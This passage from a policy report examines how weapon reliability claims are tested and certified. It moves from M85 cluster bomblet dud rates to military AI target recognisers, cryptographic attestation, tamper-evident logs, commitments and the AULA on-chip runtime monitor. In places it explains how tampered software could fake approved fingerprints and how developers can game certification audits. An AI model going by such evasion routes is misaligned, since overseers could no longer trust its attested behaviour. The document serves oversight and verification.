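Their study compares the claims for the M85 with results from a Norwegian test range and from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the bomblet in 2006:

| Origin of the figure | Failure rate | What it covers |
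|---|---|---|
| IMI's claim, 2007 | 0.06% | Armed duds only |
| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | All duds |
| British stock on the Norwegian range, 2005 | 2.3% | All duds |
| Norwegian stock, before the 2006 trial | 2.04% | All duds |
| Norwegian stock, 2006 | 1.11% | 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets |
| Three sites in Lebanon | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | 42 duds among 392 bomblets |

IMI's figure is so low partly because it leaves out duds that never armed, on the theory that they are not hazardous. Norwegian researchers tested this by putting 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did. Roughly half the duds in Lebanon were armed, so even by IMI's measure the failure rate there was about 5 per cent, some 80 times the rate IMI claimed.

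### How solid the Lebanon figures are

At each site, a clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil. The researchers used empty shell casings and other parts to work out how many shells had opened there. They left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. At one site, including three such shells would have raised the failure rate from 12.2 to 25 per cent. Leaving them out favoured the bomblet, even though one of the three authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears cluster munitions and opposes their use.

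The samples are small. The 12.2 per cent figure represents six duds from a single shell, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 25 per cent. Clearance organisations also reported only sites where they had found duds, so the average for all M85s fired in Lebanon may have been lower. King and colleagues did not claim to have measured that average. A different organisation searched another site less thoroughly and estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent.

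Still, site selection cannot explain the gap. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the four shells at the first site would have left about two duds. If bomblets fail independently, the chance of their leaving the 19 found there is less than one in a billion.

British experience in Iraq points the same way, though the evidence is anecdotal. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch, which thought the promised low failure rate had led British forces to take less care, which would have added to the danger.

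### Why the test result did not carry over

The 2006 trial used 9,408 bomblets but barely tested the self-destruct mechanism, which is a backup to the main fuze. The range is flat, hard gravel, on which the main fuze works well, and 9,278 bomblets exploded without the backup. Another 95 never armed, so the backup could not act. It was needed and able to act in only 35 bomblets, and it failed in nine of them.

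On soft ground, many more bomblets would have failed to explode on impact and depended on the self-destruct backup. If 20 per cent of the armed ones had done so, and the backup had again failed in about a quarter of cases, about 5 per cent would have been left as armed duds. Adding the 1 per cent that never armed gives a total of about 6 per cent. The Norwegian government had declared in 2004 that its limit of 1 per cent applied whatever the terrain or climate.

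The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, so soft ground does not explain the results there. The propellant may have contributed, because a stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage bomblets as they leave it. In the Norwegian trial, the failure rate was 0.92 per cent with the weaker charge and 1.47 per cent with the stronger one. Israeli guns can fire an even stronger charge. The bomblets in Lebanon were also about 16 years old, against eight or nine in the trial, but King and colleagues doubt that age mattered much. Nobody has established which difference was decisive, and a certifier could not have known from the test report beforehand.

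The mathematics gives no protection against this. The bound of 3/*n* applies to trials drawn from the same conditions as the test. If a share *w* of the situations in the field are of a kind that testers never tried, the weapon might fail in all of them. After 3,000 clean trials, the most that the test alone can support is:

field failure rate ≤ (1 − *w*) × 0.001 + *w*

If 10 per cent of situations are untested, the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 10.1 per cent. Thirty trials on mud would be much more useful than another 30,000 on the same gravel, which would hardly change the limit.

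Tests can also be harsher than the field. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) mentions a test in which rockets cooled to −25°F (−32°C) had a dud rate of 23 per cent. Their dud rate in the Gulf War may have been lower, but the US Army had not retested them at desert temperatures.

### Design features in place of a failure rate

During the 2007 negotiations on a ban on cluster munitions, several states wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, a failure rate below 1 per cent, or both. Borrie (2008) reports in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that the M85 study made "a strong impression" on many delegates at a conference in Vienna that December. At the final negotiations in Dublin, the diplomat in charge of the definition often asked Colin King, who co-wrote the study, for a technical assessment of proposed exemptions.

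The resulting *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) contains no failure rate. It exempts a weapon with explosive submunitions, the treaty's word for bomblets and similar charges, only if the weapon has all of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
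- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any. The M85 fails this check because each shell holds 49 bomblets weighing less than 300 grams each. The limit on numbers also reduces the harm if a reliability claim is wrong. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, a weapon with nine submunitions leaves fewer than one dud on average, while a shell with 49 M85s leaves about five. Even at a 1 per cent failure rate, a full load of 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each would leave about 77 duds.

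The list is partly a political compromise. Borrie describes some states trying to protect weapons they already owned and others opposing any exemption. A submunition can also meet the design criteria even if its electronic self-destruct mechanism often fails. The convention allows that risk for a few large submunitions. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed away from the negotiations and are not bound by the convention.

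Lithuania revived the argument about reliability in September 2024, when it gave notice that it was leaving the convention and cited improved munitions with "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features". Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in response, and its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no new cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions. The passage of Lithuania's notice quoted in Østern's *M85 study revisited* (2025) gives no failure rate. Until someone publishes results from realistic conditions, the M85's history is a good reason to doubt Lithuania's claim.

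### From bomblets to AI

The same sample sizes apply to AI. To show that a target recogniser mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in a million for a missile launcher, testers would need to run it on about three million trucks without a mistake. At 1,000 real trucks a day, this would take more than eight years. A simulator producing ten images a second would need less than four days, but simulated trucks may differ from real ones as much as the gravel range differed from Lebanon.

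The trials must also be independent. If testers film 50 trucks and extract 60 images of each, the resulting 3,000 images may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. The upper bound could then be closer to 6 per cent than to 0.1 per cent.

A supplier could also repeat IMI's choice of what to count. Suppose software marks 100 civilian trucks as targets during a trial and an alert operator rejects 95 of them. The supplier might report five errors, but an exhausted operator in a war might approve many more of the trucks. A targeting program and its monitor could also rely on the same hospital list, much as the M85's two fuzes share a detonator. Treating the program and monitor as independent in an assurance case would be the same mistake as multiplying the two fuzes' failure rates.

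In other ways AI is harder to check than bomblets. A dud is a physical object, so deminers could count duds in Lebanon without IMI's help. After a mistaken attack, outsiders may find a destroyed truck, but they need the system's records to learn how many other trucks it classified correctly. Failure is also much harder to define for AI than for a bomblet, which either explodes or doesn't.

An enemy can deliberately look for a classifier's weaknesses, whereas mud exposes a bomblet's weaknesses only by chance. A software flaw can also affect more weapons than a bent pin, which disables one bomblet. Every copy of a program has the same flaw, so a whole fleet might misidentify the same kind of truck on the same day.

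Testing a bomblet destroys it, but engineers can run the same software millions of times, replay a failure and correct every copy. The corrected version then needs new trials, at least for whatever the change could affect.

Certifiers could also follow the convention's approach by limiting how many munitions one operator may launch, how large an area the munitions may search and for how long. An inspector can check these limits without knowing the classifier's error rate, and the limits would reduce the damage if that rate turned out to be ten times higher in the field than on the test range.

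## Showing that the fielded system is the certified one, and what the public can check

A certificate covers the version of a weapon that the testers examined. The version that a unit launches a year later may contain a retrained classifier, an old hospital list loaded by mistake, or code that an enemy has altered. The armed force may not notice the difference, and outsiders usually cannot see either version. Cryptography helps with both problems, although it proves less about a weapon than it may seem to.

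### Which software is running?

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, usually 256 bits long, that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single number in a neural network produces a completely different fingerprint. A certifier can therefore record the fingerprints of the approved classifier, monitor, thresholds and hospital list, and anyone who later has the files can check whether they match the approved versions.

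A weapon that has been tampered with could still report the approved fingerprints while running something else. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which software a device is running, makes this much harder. A secure chip calculates the fingerprints as the software loads and signs them with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Before launching a loitering munition, the ground station could send it a random number, which the chip would sign together with the fingerprints. The station would compare the fingerprints with the approved list and block the launch if they differed. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can fool the station by replaying an old answer.

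In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to test results. They loaded a language model, a test program and test data into a protected part of a cloud computer. The computer's hardware then signed a statement linking the fingerprints of all three to the score. In their design, the statement goes into a public log, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that earned the score. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such evidence in court after an accident. A defence ministry could also use it after a mistaken attack.

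The prototype ran a model with 8 billion parameters at only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Even so, a test with 136 scenarios of 1,000 tokens each would take about 21 hours and cost about $8, which any ministry could afford.

A bigger obstacle is that everyone has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have also found ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that sceptics can choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test data.

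A chip can also verify only the software it measures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) speculates that secure chips in military drones could verify which limits on behaviour the drones contain, but treats installing the chips as a difficult problem. For example, a drone might carry one computer that the chip verifies for inspectors and a second, unverified computer that controls the weapon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open how other states could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

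### A rescue drone with its orders on a chip

Attestation can show which rules a system contains, but not whether it follows them. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper by Natasha Blycha and six co-authors, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) as a way to connect a system's rules to its behaviour. The paper is mostly about AI agents in business and government, with a short part on defence.

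Under AULA, a defence ministry would register each autonomous system together with a cryptographic record of its model's state. The ministry would recheck that state at set points. If the model had changed without authorisation, the ministry could narrow or withdraw the system's permission to act. Lawyers could attach their weapons review to the registered state, so they would know that a new review might be due if the state changed.

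The paper's example is a fictional rescue drone that the forces of "State A" use to search the mountains. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs of it with executable clauses. Each clause states a condition, what the drone may or may not do when it applies, and whom the system must notify. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature, which records that officer as the person who set the drone's limits. For an armed system, the rules of engagement would become clauses in the same way.

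Four of the clauses run on a dedicated chip inside the drone, and two run on the ministry's servers. One of the four might, for example, confine the drone to a certain valley for 40 minutes. The chip checks each manoeuvre before the drone makes it and blocks any that would break one of these four clauses, even when a mountain cuts off the radio link. The servers check the drone's records against the other two clauses once the link returns, so they can detect a violation only after it has happened.

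The chip is essentially a runtime monitor that takes its limits from a signed order. It can't receive new orders while the link is down. If the commander cancelled the mission five minutes after take-off, just after the drone had lost contact, the drone could continue for another 35 minutes. A shorter time limit would reduce this risk, but the drone would also abandon more searches.

When the link returns, the drone sends back signed records of the chip's decisions, tied to the version of the plan that was in force. Investigators can then see which clause permitted a manoeuvre and who approved the plan, but not whether the officer thought about the plan before signing. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture does not prevent careless approval.

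AULA is still a design, and the paper reports no empirical validation. Simulations on a supercomputer are comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without AULA, and the results will appear separately. The claim that the architecture prevents certain failures by construction still needs a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks. Blycha and colleagues also warn that badly drafted clauses could do more harm than they prevent.

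They leave lethal weapons to a later paper, and judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. A valley's boundary is easy to write as a clause, but deciding who is a civilian would be as hard on this chip as in Arkin's governor.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

An armed force could alter its records after an attack to hide a mistake. To make this detectable, each new record can include the fingerprint of the previous one. If someone deletes the record of an attack, the next record no longer matches the one before it. The keeper of the log could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later records, so an outside body should regularly receive the latest fingerprint. If the body received one on Monday evening, it could detect any change made on Tuesday to Monday's records.

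AULA's registry would work this way, but no such chain can reveal an event that the device never recorded. A separate count of munitions used would help, because if a unit had used twelve and its log listed only eleven attacks, investigators would know to look for a twelfth attack.

With reliable records, outsiders could settle disputes that they currently cannot. Lawfare describes a March 2021 United Nations report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way. A signed record tied to that drone could have shown whether an operator had selected the targets.

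*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled the attacks of armed uncrewed vehicles. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, describes a treaty organisation that would help verify such records. Cryptographic checks would tie each record to a particular weapon and time. Such a record is good evidence that a person gave a command, but much weaker evidence of control in any fuller sense, because an operator who approves every suggestion within a second still leaves a complete record.

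### A fingerprint now, the file later

A ministry may be unwilling to publish its test results while a weapon is in service. It can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. Suppose the ministry tests a target recogniser in March 2027:

1. It puts the software, the test procedure and the results into one file, *m*.
2. It generates a secret random number, *r*, of 256 bits.
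3. It calculates the fingerprint *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, and prints *c* in the official gazette.
4. In 2029, after a mistaken attack, it gives *r* and *m* to a court, which repeats the calculation and compares the result with the gazette.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties that make this work. One is that the commitment is "hiding", which means that *c* reveals nothing about the file. Without the random number, if the file contained only an error rate between 0.0 and 99.9 per cent, an enemy could calculate the fingerprints of all 1,000 possible values and see which one matched. With an unknown 256-bit number mixed in, there are far too many combinations to try.

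The commitment is also "binding", meaning that the ministry cannot open it to reveal a different file. To cheat, the ministry would need two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

If the fingerprints match in 2029, the court knows that nobody has altered the file since March 2027. The match does not show whether the tests were realistic, or even whether anyone carried them out, because a ministry can commit to invented results as easily as to real ones. The court also needs attestation records from the munition to establish that the munition was running the software in the file.

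A ministry could also publish ten fingerprints for ten different sets of results and later release only the most flattering set. To prevent this, it should publish one numbered fingerprint per software version and eventually release the results behind every one. If it refuses to release a file, the public will still know that the file exists.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes related techniques for tracking warheads under a treaty, to complement other kinds of verification. That seems the right role for commitments in military AI too.

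The order of events matters as much as the cryptography. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can produce a model that passes the audit but performs badly on new data of the same kind. The certificate is then misleading, even though the cryptography is sound. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose using test data that are independent of the model and its training, and collecting fresh data for each audit. The ministry should therefore publish the software's fingerprint before an independent tester chooses the test images.

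### Proving a score without showing the model

Opening a commitment reveals the file, but a zero-knowledge proof could let a ministry prove a test score while keeping the model secret permanently. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement would be that the model with a given published fingerprint gives specific answers to specific test questions.

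*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that could handle many types of model but was slow. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key.

These proofs have since become much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects timings for several newer systems, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed one of them, zkLLM, on another model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which the developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the test. The times in the table come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

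| Source | Model | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Tiny language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| *Toward Web 4.0* | Image classifier VGG-16 | 15 million | 88.3 seconds with an early system, 2.2 with a newer one |
| Liang and colleagues | Four language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds for 512 tokens |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
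| *Toward Web 4.0* | A language model, using zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | A language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

Liang and colleagues got their figures by adding up the times for separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof might take longer. Checking a proof is much quicker than making one and took less than half a second in their tests.

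For a small image classifier, the proving times are already manageable. At 2.2 seconds per image, proving the answers to 149 test images would take about five and a half minutes. The 53,640 images needed to cover 360 combinations of operating conditions would take about 33 hours. A real target recogniser would probably use larger images and take longer, but testing happens before deployment, so a few days would be acceptable.

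For the largest language models, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and that generating them for leading models took orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use. Methods that need less computation reveal more. For example, the lightweight protocol in the table's fourth source avoids most of the computation, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, which a ministry might want to keep secret.

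Keeping test data secret also limits what the public can check. Anyone who checks a proof in Liang and colleagues' protocol needs the test questions, so a ministry that wanted to protect its reconnaissance images could convince a cleared tester but not the public. A proof can hide the questions too, but then the public learns only that the model did well on an undisclosed test. South and colleagues concede that such a proof "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

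### People who may see the secrets

Someone outside the programme therefore still has to judge whether the tests were any good. Nuclear weapons inspectors can rely partly on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts checking compliance with a missile treaty used neutron measurements to tell one type of missile from another. No comparable measurement can show whether a target recogniser will mistake trucks for launchers.

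Independent testers with security clearances could examine the software and choose their own test images. They would publish a short statement giving the software's fingerprint, the kinds of conditions they tried and whether the software met the required limits. Bruun and Goussac would accept in-house testers as well as outside ones, but the public would find an in-house tester less convincing than one whom parliament appoints and pays. The Nimrod review showed that even an outside adviser may not check carefully enough.

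Inspectors may not need to see the whole system. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes inspections limited to "verification zones", the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. Anti-tamper techniques then prevent changes to the code after inspection. This approach suits a weapon that, under its rules, only a person may release. It is less helpful if the rules allow AI to choose targets and inspectors need to know how well it does so.

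A parliamentary committee can question ministers and officers in closed session and ask why the force fielded a weapon despite a bad test. Its power depends on getting the documents, which members of Congress were still demanding months after the attack on the school in Iran. Legislators have little time and often little technical knowledge, so they would get more from a cleared tester's report than from the raw data.

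Incident data would show how the weapon performs in war. The useful figures are the numbers of attacks, mistaken attacks, blocks by the monitor and overrides by operators. Without the total number of attacks, three mistakes could mean three in 50 or three in 5,000. If a force reported 400 attacks and no mistakes, this would rule out an error rate above about 0.75 per cent, but only if the force had discovered every mistake and the attacks were independent. A force that rarely visits the places it has struck will miss many of its mistakes, so aid organisations and journalists should be able to submit cases.

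Few of these checks will exist unless someone requires them. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the regulated weapons had no oversight.

### What an enemy learns from a published rule

Armed forces object that an enemy can exploit whatever they publish. If an enemy knows that a munition will not strike within 300 metres of a hospital, it can park a missile launcher 290 metres away. If it knows that the classifier often misses launchers covered with branches, it will cover its launchers with branches. Both dangers are real, and the second could lead to the deaths of soldiers who rely on the weapon.

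The public also has a strong claim to evidence, because soldiers and taxpayers bear the consequences when a weapon does not work as promised, and civilians near the fighting may die. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Their families would have little reason to trust the responsible force's claim that it had tested its weapons thoroughly if nobody outside that force could check it.

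The conflict is smaller than it looks, because different pieces of information carry very different risks:

| Information | What an enemy could gain | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon may not attack near hospitals | Little, since the law already protects them | Everyone |
| The exact distance | The best place to park a launcher | Cleared testers, with a public commitment |
| What the weapon does when it loses its link | A reason to jam it | Cleared testers, with a public commitment |
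| Error rates for each type of camouflage | The best disguise | Cleared testers, with a public commitment |
| Who approved the weapon and for which surroundings | Some idea of where it won't appear | Everyone, in most cases |
| Total attacks and known mistakes | Little, if published after a delay | Everyone |

Some secrets also lose their military value as the enemy observes the system. An enemy whose launchers survive beside hospitals will work out roughly how close they must be to be spared, and one that jams a munition can watch what it does. After that, secrecy mainly keeps the information from the force's own public. A commitment suits such secrets because the ministry can open it once they have lost their military value.

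States already publish more than the objection suggests. Australia's defence department has put its AI policy settings online, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, they require an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, documented delegations of authority, and a traceable link between a system's inputs and outputs. An investigator or a member of parliament can ask for the officer's name and the documents without an enemy learning how to deceive a sensor. The United States publishes Directive 3000.09, and the FCAS forum put its minutes online while the design was still under discussion.

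These examples are mostly about procedures. None gives the public an error rate or a test result for a weapon that uses AI, so they are evidence that rules can be made public, but not that performance data can be.

The American summary of the Kunduz attack went further, though it concerned a crewed aircraft. It disclosed both a serious weakness in how crews consulted the no-strike list and the remedy. MSF and the public could therefore learn why the list had failed to protect the hospital, and the command had already tried to fix the fault before an enemy could read about it in the summary.
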